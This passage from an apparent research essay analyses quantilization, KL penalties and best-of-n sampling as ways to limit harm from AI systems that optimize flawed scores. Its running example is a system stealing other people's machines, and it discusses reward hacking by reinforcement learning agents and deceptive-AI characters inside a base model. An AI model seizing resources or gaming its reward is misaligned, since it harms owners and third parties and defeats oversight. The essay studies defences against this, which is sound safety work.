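Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the latest trained model. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies every plan's probability by *e*<sup>*ηr*</sup> and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, where *r* is the plan's score and *η* sets how far a round can move. After *t* rounds, the multiplier is *e*<sup>*tηr*</sup>. They prove that if the rounds are solved accurately enough, the average score approaches the maximum and, on most prompts,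 the model keeps at least half of the base model's probability of giving a best answer. Their complete guarantees for practical algorithms assume a simplified model that learns only how to weight fixed features.

This is good news if the highest-scoring answer is a correct proof. In the computation example it is theft. Suppose scheduling scores 0, the better algorithm 0.5 and theft 1, with *η* = 1. If the reference stays fixed at the base model, the best solution gives theft a probability of 0.26%. With resets, the shares change as follows:

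| Rounds | Better algorithm | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 53% | 7% |
| 7 | 62% | 21% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Each round stays close to the one before, so an engineer who checks only the distance from the latest reference would see nothing unusual. She would need to keep the original model for comparison and estimate *p* again after each reset. The direction of change is hard to predict. For example, in the experiment by Alparslan and colleagues described earlier, the rate of instrumental reasoning first rose and then fell during reinforcement learning.

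## What quantilization guarantees when the base distribution is trusted

A quantilizer always samples from the same base distribution, so it doesn't drift from the model its engineer first examined, as a system can over repeated rounds of training. If plans drawn from that distribution cause little harm on average, a short proof shows that the quantilizer's average harm is also limited, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

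### The rule and its proof

Let *P*(*x*) be the base probability of plan *x*. List the plans from the highest score to the lowest, putting ties in any order. Then go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches *q*. The plan at which this happens is the boundary plan. Carey defines the quantilizer's probabilities, *Q*(*x*), as follows:

- Each plan above the boundary plan gets *P*(*x*)/*q*.
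- The boundary plan gets whatever probability is left.
- Each plan below it gets zero.

For example, if *q* = 0.05 and each row of the original table counts as one plan, theft has a probability of 0.001/0.05, or 2%. The better algorithm is the boundary plan, so it has the remaining 98%, and scheduling has zero probability.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that *Q*(*x*) is at most *P*(*x*)/*q* for every plan. This is obvious for all plans except the boundary plan. The boundary plan and those above it have a total base probability of at least *q*, so if each of them got *P*(*x*)/*q*, their probabilities would add up to at least 1. The boundary plan gets only enough to bring the total to 1, so its probability can't exceed *P*(*x*)/*q* either.

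The second step brings in a cost *c*(*x*), which can be any harm that the score leaves out, provided it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by *c*(*x*) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *Q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. According to MIRI's summary, it is at most 10 times the base distribution's for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

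### What trust means here

Trusting a base distribution here means believing that its expected cost is low, even though some of its plans may be terrible. Suppose that taking other people's machines costs 1,000 units and that the other plans in the example cost nothing. Theft makes up 0.1% of the proposals, so the base distribution costs 1 unit on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses theft 10% of the time and costs 100 units on average, which is exactly the limit of 1/*q* times the base distribution's expected cost.

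The quantilizer reaches the limit because all the harmful plans are at the top of the ranking. If the harmful plans were instead badly written schedules that deleted the owner's data, they would rank too low for the quantilizer to return, and it would cause no harm. The limit holds in both cases, so the owner doesn't need to know which one applies.

The proof of the guarantee requires a finite average hidden cost, but no upper limit on the cost of a single action. A reader's comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, warns instead that the guarantee disappears without such a limit. A limit does make the average much easier to estimate from samples. If no theft can cost more than 1,000 units and 3,000 sampled plans include no thefts, the rule of three puts theft's contribution to the average cost at no more than about 1 unit.

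The guarantee also applies to errors in the score. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures of best-of-*n* to scores that are accurate only on a model's typical outputs. Let *c*(*x*) be the amount by which the score overrates plan *x*, or zero if it doesn't overrate it. If *c*(*x*) averages 0.01 over the base distribution, it averages at most 0.1 over the plans a 0.1-quantilizer chooses.

### Why no other rule does better

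Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal when a designer knows only that the cost is never negative and that the base distribution incurs little of it on average. In that case, no rule with the same worst-case limit on cost has a higher expected score.

To see why, suppose an adversary chooses the costs after seeing the rule. If the rule makes some plan 50 times as likely as the base distribution does, the adversary can put all the cost on that plan. If the base distribution's average cost is 1 unit, the rule's is then 50. To keep the worst case at 1/*q* units, a rule must make no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that limit by giving the top-scoring plan 1/*q* times its base probability, then doing the same for the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

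This also explains why the rule picks at random. Always returning the plan at the 95th percentile would lose the guarantee, even though it avoids the highest scores. If that exact text has a base probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>, always returning it makes it 10<sup>30</sup> times as likely, and the adversary can assign all the harm to it. Carey points out that methods that add an imitation reward to the score have the same weakness if they settle on a single action.

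*Satisficing*, or accepting any plan that is good enough, doesn't limit the cost either, because theft and handing the job to a maximizer are both good enough. MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise, and notes that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if its base distribution gives that a very low probability.

The theorem assumes that the designer has no idea where the costs are, but an owner may have good reason to suspect the highest-scoring proposals. She could discard the top 1% of proposals and sample from the next 9%. In the example, this rule returns the better algorithm every time and has zero cost, while the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer has a cost of 10 units. If her suspicion is wrong, she loses some score, and the limit on cost rises from 10 to about 11 times the base distribution's cost, because she is sampling from 9% of the proposals instead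 of 10%. That downside seems small, although she has to guess where to set the cutoff.

### Choosing *q*

If plans drawn from the base distribution cause at most *C* units of harm on average and the owner can tolerate *T*, she needs a *q* of at least *C*/*T*. With *C* = 1 and a tolerance of 20 units, *q* can be as low as 0.05. The lowest permissible *q* isn't always the best one, because the last reductions in *q* may raise the score very little while allowing more harm.

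Suppose a plan's score is the estimated chance of finishing on time, which is 0 for scheduling, 0.5 for the better algorithm and 1 for theft. Finishing on time is worth 100 units to the owner.

| *q* | Better algorithm | Theft | Expected score | Expected cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.505 | 10 | 40.5 |
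| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.51 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 0.55 | 100 | −45 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 | −900 |

Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 replaces useless schedules with the better algorithm. Below 0.1, no useless schedules remain, so the score can rise only by choosing theft more often. A 0.1-quantilizer has about half the score and 1% of the cost of always taking the highest-scoring plan.

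The owner can find the best *q* without knowing that theft is the problem. She scores a large sample of plans, calculates the expected score for several values of *q*, and chooses the *q* that maximizes 100 × (expected score) − *C*/*q*. This formula gives the worst case for each *q*, which here equals the last column. If *C* were above about 5 units, the worst case would be negative for every *q*, and she would have no guarantee that the system was worth running.

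### When imitation or maximization is better

A score can leave out benefits as well as harms. Carey analysed this by treating a plan's true value as the score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −*k* under the base distribution. The table shows which rule has the best guaranteed performance under this assumption. Imitation means sampling from the base distribution with no selection, as a quantilizer with *q* = 1 does.

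| What the score may leave out | Best rule | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of any size, but benefits of at most *b* per plan | Quantilization | Expected score − *k*/*q* − (1 − *q*)*b*/*q* |
| Benefits of any size, but costs of at most *m* per plan | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − *m*, or the base distribution's expected score − *k* |
| Costs and benefits of any size | Imitation | The base distribution's expected score − *k* |

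When *b* is zero, the top row gives Taylor's guarantee. Even small hidden benefits weaken it considerably. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer can lose at most 10 units to hidden costs if there are no hidden benefits, but up to 55 if each plan may have a hidden benefit of up to 5. In the worst case, the bottom 90% of plans each have a hidden benefit of 5 and the top 10% each have a hidden cost of 55. The base distribution still averages −1, but the quantilizer keeps only the plans with hidden costs.

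Even when quantilization is the best rule in the top row, strong selection may not be worthwhile. If nearly all plans have the same score, lowering *q* raises the limit on cost and gains almost nothing, so the best setting is *q* = 1. If *k* and *b* are both zero, no plan in the base distribution can have a hidden cost, so *q* can be as small as the owner likes.

In the middle row, either always choosing theft or imitation guarantees at least as much as any compromise between them. If hidden costs can't exceed 20 units per plan, the values above mean that theft guarantees 100 − 20 = 80 units and imitation about 4. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 30.5, because every plan it keeps could carry the full 20-unit cost, masked by enormous hidden benefits in the schedules it discards. If hidden costs could reach 1,000 units, theft would guarantee −900 and the quantilizer −949.5, while imitation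 would still guarantee about 4.

If both costs and benefits are unlimited, any departure from the base distribution is risky. A rule that differs from it must choose some plan more often and another less often. An adversary can give the first plan an enormous hidden cost and the second an enormous hidden benefit, so that the two cancel out under the base distribution but not under the rule.

The top row fits the week-long computation well, because reordering jobs can hardly bring the owner a huge benefit that the score misses, while theft can cause huge harm. The row fits a system that runs a company or advises a government much less well, because ordinary decisions there can have large good and bad effects that no score captures.

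### Carey's experiments

In 2019 Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | How quickly it reaches the finish |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | How long the robot keeps going, plus distance travelled |
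| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey trained neural networks to copy the top fraction *q* of demonstrations, ranked by score. The reported results cover values of *q* from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each. Carey also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the score.

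The maximizers all exploited their scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers on all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than the imitators in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger *q* hardly improved on it. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true for the maximizers, but true for the imitators only in Hopper.

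Theory had predicted the best results in Video Pinball, the only task in which the hidden part was never positive, but the results there were disappointing. One likely reason is a shortage of data. With *q* = 0.01, the network was trained on about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The guarantee covers exact sampling from the top fraction, which a network trained on four games approximates poorly. In Video Pinball, a smaller *q* didn't lead to clearly higher scores, so the training had not reproduced the intended selection.

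Hopper also had the advantage that forward lean correlated with good performance among the human demonstrations, so selecting for lean also selected better demonstrations. The experiments therefore support imitating people over maximizing a bad score, but they barely test how harm grows as *q* shrinks.

### Best-of-*n* as an approximation

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but sampling plans from a language model is easy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests drawing 1/*q* plans and returning the best, which is best-of-*n* with *n* = 1/*q*. Quantilization and best-of-*n* can each make a plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but within that limit they distribute probability differently.

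| | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase for a plan | 10 times | 10 times |
| Average percentile of the chosen plan | 95th | 91st |
| Chance of a plan from outside the top tenth | 0% | 35% |
| Better algorithm in the example | 99% | 64% |
| Theft in the example | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the base, at most | 2.3 nats | 1.4 nats |

If no single plan takes up much of the base distribution, as the percentiles require, a quantilizer makes every plan in its top tenth ten times as likely. Best-of-10 raises the probability that much only for plans at the very top. A plan at the edge of the top tenth becomes about 3.9 times as likely, and some of the remaining probability goes to worse plans, which are returned when all ten samples fall below the top tenth. In the example, best-of-10 returns a useless schedule in about a third of runs, with the same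 risk of theft as the quantilizer.

However, best-of-10 looks safer by KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) helps explain the difference by bounding the *Rényi divergences*, a family of distances, for best-of-*n*. A parameter *α* sets how heavily each distance weights the plans whose probability rose most. At *α* = 1 the distance is KL divergence, and as *α* grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any plan's probability rose. The bound then approaches ln *n*, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. This largest increase is the relevant measure for an owner who fears that all the harm is in a few plans.

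Khalaf and colleagues designed *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for any rule with the same average score. If it draws ten candidates on average, it can make a plan up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, as best-of-10 can, and its average percentile is close to best-of-10's. A quantilizer still achieves a higher average percentile under the same limit on how much more likely any plan can become.

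A system can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans and choosing at random among the best 100. Each draw has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, so no plan becomes more than 1,000 × 1%, or ten, times as likely as it was under the base distribution. In the example, this rule returns the better algorithm about 95% of the time, but it takes 100 times as many draws as best-of-10.

If the same task comes up often, the engineer can reduce the computation by scoring 10,000 plans once and recording the score of the thousandth best. For each later choice, the system draws plans until one beats that score, which takes ten draws on average. The real fraction of plans that beat it should be between about 9.4% and 10.6%. For *q* = 0.001, a sample of 10,000 would be too small, because only ten plans would lie above the threshold. The real fraction could then be as low as 0.05%, which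 would double the limit on expected harm.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that quantilization is worthwhile, because selection adds only log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits of improvement for about 1/*q* draws, or about 10 bits for a thousand draws. The post also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from.

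The table of settings supports part of the post's argument. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 multiplies both the expected score and the expected cost by ten. But it also multiplies the value minus the cost by ten, from about 4 units to 40.5. Selection is worthwhile here because the base distribution was already worth sampling from. If the base distribution's expected cost were 6 units instead of 1, with all the cost still in theft, sampling from it directly would lose about 1 unit per run, and the 0.1-quantilizer would lose about 10.

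## How to test whether a base distribution deserves trust

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of its base distribution, so an owner who relies on this limit needs evidence that plans drawn from the base do little harm on average. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error. They also caution that accepting more risk will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. An owner can replace the word "trusted" with four testable questions.

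| Question | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour does the base reproduce? | Harmful plans are common in the base | Plans drawn without any selection already do harm |
| Does an imitator stay faithful in unfamiliar situations? | It proposes things that the people it imitates would never do | Its plans for unusual tasks differ from those people's plans |
| Does the trust apply to single steps or to whole plans? | Ordinary steps add up to a plan nobody would carry out | Each step is fairly probable under the base, but the whole plan is extremely improbable |
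| Where do the top-scoring plans come from, and how many plans work? | Selection returns another optimizer's plans, or requires a tiny *q* | One source dominates the top fraction, or hardly any draws succeed |

### Whose behaviour the base reproduces

If the base distribution comes from records of what people did, familiar plans are common in it. *when to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, gives a reason to trust such plans: a teacher who writes a score may forget some failures, but she should remember the mistakes she often makes herself. For the week-long computation, the records might be plans by system administrators who faced similar deadlines. If 3,000 such plans include no theft, the rule of three puts theft at no more than about 0.1% of the base, so a 0.1-quantilizer would steal in at most about 1% of runs. But it could only choose among old plans, which may not fit the new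 job.

A model that imitates people can write new plans, and its prompt determines which plans are common. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to do the task, but notes that the model might instead write as someone who only thinks he is good, as a brilliant biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics more likely, or as a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. Stronger selection makes a rare character's plans more likely to be returned if they score highly. For example, if one plan in 10,000 came from the deceptive AI and those plans scored highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 would return one of them in 10% of runs. Asking for an "extremely capable" person also changes the base distribution, so the owner would have to test it again.

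A very accurate imitator can propose too little variety. If it assigns 99% probability to an administrator reordering the jobs, a 0.1-quantilizer still picks reordering at least 90% of the time. A designer could add variety by predicting what the administrator would do in slightly different circumstances, such as after reading a different e-mail or seeing her options in another order. Some of these changes would make her decisions worse, so the designer should test the varied predictions too.

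A uniform draw over actions mostly produces aimless behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that such behaviour is useless but benign in complex environments, and in their model catastrophe requires competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and not get up. A coding agent acting at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get even one change accepted.

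They also prove that a KL penalty towards such an uninformed base can lead to better results than the base. However little information the score carries about what the designer wants, optimizing some score at some strength will beat the base, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement or specify which strength to use.

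Whether a uniform draw is safe also depends on the action list. Random keystrokes hardly ever form a command that takes over other machines. But if the list contains ten complete commands and one of them copies the job to every machine on the network, a uniform draw selects that command 10% of the time.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Training an imitator makes a trusted person's actions probable under the imitator, but it doesn't ensure that the person would do everything the imitator does. Suppose an administrator never steals machines, but her imitator proposes theft once in 1,000 plans. The KL divergence of her behaviour from the imitator's is 0.001 nats. A system that steals in 1% of runs can have a divergence of 0.014 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the administrator is infinite because her probability of stealing is zero.

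Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how an optimizer could exploit this gap. They studied an ideal *Bayesian imitator*, which considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves. It gives shorter hypotheses more weight at first, shifts weight towards those that predict her recorded actions well, and averages their predictions. Their argument has five steps:

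1. Choose an event that has never happened but is easy to describe, such as every machine on the network being idle at once.
2. For each hypothesis about the person, construct a variant that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts behaviour with a nearly maximal score.
3. The variant needs extra bits to describe the event, the score and a search for high-scoring behaviour. If these take 300 bits, the variant starts with at least 2<sup>-300</sup>, or about 10<sup>-90</sup>, of the original's weight.
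4. Both versions predict every action before the event equally well, so the records can't change their relative weight.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring behaviour a probability of at least about 10<sup>-90</sup>, even if the person would never act that way.

Even with that tiny probability, a system can switch to the behaviour completely at a KL divergence of only 300 × ln 2, or about 208 nats, from the imitator. Zhu and colleagues measured a gap of about 228 nats between a trained agent and its base model over complete runs, so a divergence of this size is realistic. Even a limit of one nat would allow the behaviour in about 0.5% of cases. A quantilizer that chooses whole plans with *q* = 0.001 would raise its probability only to about 10<sup>-87</sup>. The argument is therefore much more worrying for KL penalties than for quantilizers, unless the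 imitator gives the bad behaviour a far higher probability than this minimum.

More data helps very little. As records accumulate, the simplest event still to come becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

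No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the experimenters also ran tests with a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. It played a student in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. A second model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent tried to maximize the total before the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral with no further training served as the base. The experimenters limited the agent's KL divergence from this base to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and built the limit into the agent's network so that training couldn't override it.

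With 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then did the same, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because the base model assigned high probability to continued silence once it had begun. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

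Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model. Their inference is plausible, but Mixtral learned from far more than teaching conversations, and its training text may well include broken transcripts. The experiment shows that an optimizer can switch a base model to simple, odd behaviour with little divergence from it, though silence is far from catastrophic. It doesn't test their claim that nearly maximal scores generally come from simple behaviour.

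Later work is consistent with this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as preserving the base model while tilting it exponentially towards reward. Such training preserves an imitator's mistakes and makes the high-scoring ones more common. Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatching experiment resembles the fourth step above, because their fine-tuning decisions fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit. The model later followed the charter 90% of the time, which is fairly faithful for an imitator, but a 0.1-quantilizer that scored plans by profit could break the charter every time.

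An engineer can test for this failure by writing tasks unlike any in the records, having the administrators plan for them, and comparing their plans with the imitator's. She should report results for familiar and unusual tasks separately. Suppose the imitator proposes theft in 0.01% of plans for familiar tasks and 5% for unusual ones, and one task in 100 is unusual. The average across all tasks is only 0.06%, but on an unusual task a 0.1-quantilizer could steal half the time.

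### Single steps and whole plans

A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole plans makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If it instead chooses each of ten steps from the top tenth of possible next steps, a whole plan can become 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely. Suppose a theft takes ten steps, and the base gives each a probability of 10%, given the steps before it. The steps might include listing the machines on the network, checking which accept connections and copying a file to one of them. The whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion, so a quantilizer over whole plans returns it with a probability of at most one in a billion. If the step towards theft always ranks highest, the step-by-step quantilizer returns the plan every time.

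To keep the limit for a ten-step plan at ten, the designer would need a *q* of about 0.79 at each step, which discards only the worst fifth of the options. For a hundred steps, she would need a *q* of about 0.977, and selection would have little effect.

Quantilizing long sequences as a whole also sacrifices performance. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a simple example shows what may be why. Suppose a system does 100 separate tasks, and plans from the base succeed at each one 10% of the time. A sequence drawn from the base averages 10 successes, and the best tenth of sequences average only about 15.5, because luck evens out over 100 tasks. Quantilizing each task separately with *q* = 0.1 would succeed at all 100.

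Quantilizing each task separately is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each task. If each task risks deleting a file, the expected number of deleted files is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. But if each task could reveal one more character of an administrator's password, the harm comes from the combination, and limiting the expected harm of each task does very little to limit the total.

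Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, extended quantilization to sequences of decisions whose harms add up. Her version uses a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite set of states in which each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The designer also has a trusted reference policy *σ* (a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation) and knows only that its average penalty is at most *η*. Let *Z*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s*) be the share of time that a policy *π* spends in state *s*, with later times usually counting for less. Kosoy's rule chooses the policy that maximizes

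average reward − *η* × (the largest value of *Z*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s*)/*Z*<sub>*σ*</sub>(*s*) over all states *s*).

The second term is the worst possible average penalty, which occurs if all the harm is in the state whose share of time has risen by the largest factor. For example, if the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time using other people's machines and a new policy spends 0.5%, the new policy's worst-case penalty is at least five times the reference policy's.

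Kosoy proved that if later rewards count for less by a constant factor per step, the best policy needs only the current state. Linear programming can compute this policy's guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the model. This makes the rule about as tractable as ordinary optimization, but the designer must know how every action changes the state. The states must also record whatever makes a combination harmful, such as how many characters of the password the system already has. A designer who isn't sure what matters could record the entire history, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the limit would become as strict as one on whole plans.

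### Plans from other optimizers

Some plans in a base distribution may come from strong selection. Suppose 2% of the plans in the administrators' records came from an earlier automated planner, and those plans have the top 2% of scores. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.02 then returns only that planner's plans. If 5% of them involve theft, so do 5% of the quantilizer's choices, although only 0.1% of the plans in the base do. A few hundred random draws from the base would probably include no theft. The owner would learn more by scoring a large sample and tracing where the top-scoring plans came from.

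The same problem arises if a system trains its next base on its own selections. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested doing this gradually, so that a model's representation of a fairly good biologist improves over time. The post's author replied that gradual changes could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model. A quantilizer won't necessarily prevent this drift because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent.

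### Too few plans that work

A base can also be harmless because hardly any of its plans achieve anything. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person does. A model trained to imitate how a person fills in the grid would usually fail, so a quantilizer based on it would rarely solve a puzzle unless *q* was very small.

Suppose one plan in a million from some base solves the task. A quantilizer that usually succeeds needs a *q* of about one in a million, so its expected harm can be a million times the base's. If the owner can tolerate 20 units of expected harm and each theft does 1,000 units of harm, no more than one in 50 million of the base's plans can involve theft. She would need about 150 million samples from the base without a theft to show that the rate is that low.

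She can check for this problem by comparing the largest *q* at which most of the selected plans work with the smallest *q* that her tolerance for harm allows. In the original example these are about 0.2 and 0.05, so she can choose a *q* between them. If the first number is smaller than the second, no *q* is both useful and safe. If plans from the base cause 30 units of harm on average and she can tolerate only 20, even sampling with no selection is too dangerous.

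### What the remedies cost

If a base distribution fails one of these tests, its owner can restrict the action list, filter the proposals, raise *q* or have a person review the plans. The table applies each remedy to the original example. The filter removes 99% of the plans that involve theft, and the reviewer rejects 90% of them. The filter and the reviewer also each wrongly reject a fifth of the plans for a better algorithm.

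| Remedy | Better algorithm | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| None, *q* = 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| Action list that allows only scheduling | 0% | 0% |
| Filter before selection, *q* = 0.1 | 81% | 0.01% |
| No filter, *q* = 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Human review of the selected plan, *q* = 0.1 | 79% | 0.1% |

A narrower action list gives the most protection and is an excellent choice when scheduling is good enough, but here it rules out every plan likely to finish on time. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about capability limits in general, which reduce both the risk from a flawed score and the value a system can produce.

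The filter does best in the table, but only because the figures assume that it catches 99% of thefts. It will tend to miss the thefts that look most like ordinary plans, and if those also score highest, a smaller *q* will make selection more likely to pick them. An owner who measures the filter's accuracy on obvious thefts will therefore overestimate how much it helps.

A larger *q* reduces theft only if the owner doesn't rerun the system when it fails. With *q* = 0.5, four runs in five return a useless schedule. If she reruns the system until it returns something else, the result is theft 1% of the time, the same as with *q* = 0.1.

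Human review takes time, and a reviewer may reject good plans because she doesn't understand them. Reading only the selected plan is quick, but reading the hundred best candidates at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours, most of the day allowed for the computation.

Cohen and colleagues propose a way to ask for human help only where the imitator is unsure. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps the hypotheses that fit the person's record well enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three such hypotheses make these predictions:

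| | Scheduling | Better algorithm | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Second hypothesis | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Third hypothesis | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 85%, and it asks for help the remaining 15% of the time. If one of the hypotheses it keeps is true, it gives no action a higher probability than the person does. An optimizer within a given KL divergence of this imitator is then also within that divergence of the person, which the Bayesian imitator doesn't guarantee.

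The imitator's requests for help eventually become rare, because a theorem from earlier work shows that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. The decline can still be slow. If the probability of a request on task *t* were *t*<sup>-0.34</sup>, the imitator would still be asking for help on nearly one task in ten after 1,000 tasks, and would ask about 14,000 times in the first million. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may miss an important hypothesis.

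Sometimes the owner can instead improve the base by making safe plans more effective. Suppose she sets aside money to rent machines, and 30% of the model's proposals then use that budget and finish on time. A 0.3-quantilizer would nearly always return a plan that works, and it would steal in at most 0.33% of runs if theft still made up 0.1% of proposals. This approach costs money and works only when she already knows a safe way to do the task.

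### Tasks that nobody has done

A safe base may not exist for a task that nobody has done. Human records contain no successful plan for curing all cancers, so an imitator would have to extrapolate far beyond them, and a uniform draw would need an extremely small *q*. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this objection. They expect their approach to allow somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe, but say that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

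The objection is much weaker for a task that a few people can do. If one expert plan in 1,000 would succeed, a *q* of 0.001 is enough. The remaining question is whether harmful plans are rare enough in the base distribution to allow a *q* that small.

A designer could also divide a new task into parts that people have done before. Biologists have never cured all cancers, but they have often designed experiments, tested drugs and run clinical trials. If a project has 50 parts and one base plan in ten succeeds at each, the designer could quantilize each part with *q* = 0.1. If the dangers lie in individual parts, such as a contaminated sample or a badly run trial, the expected harm of the whole project is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This gives little protection when the harm comes from the combination of parts, as in a plan like Yudkowsky's molecular machines, where every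 instruction might look harmless to a reviewer. Choosing 50 parts this way could make a harmful combination up to 10<sup>50</sup> times as likely.
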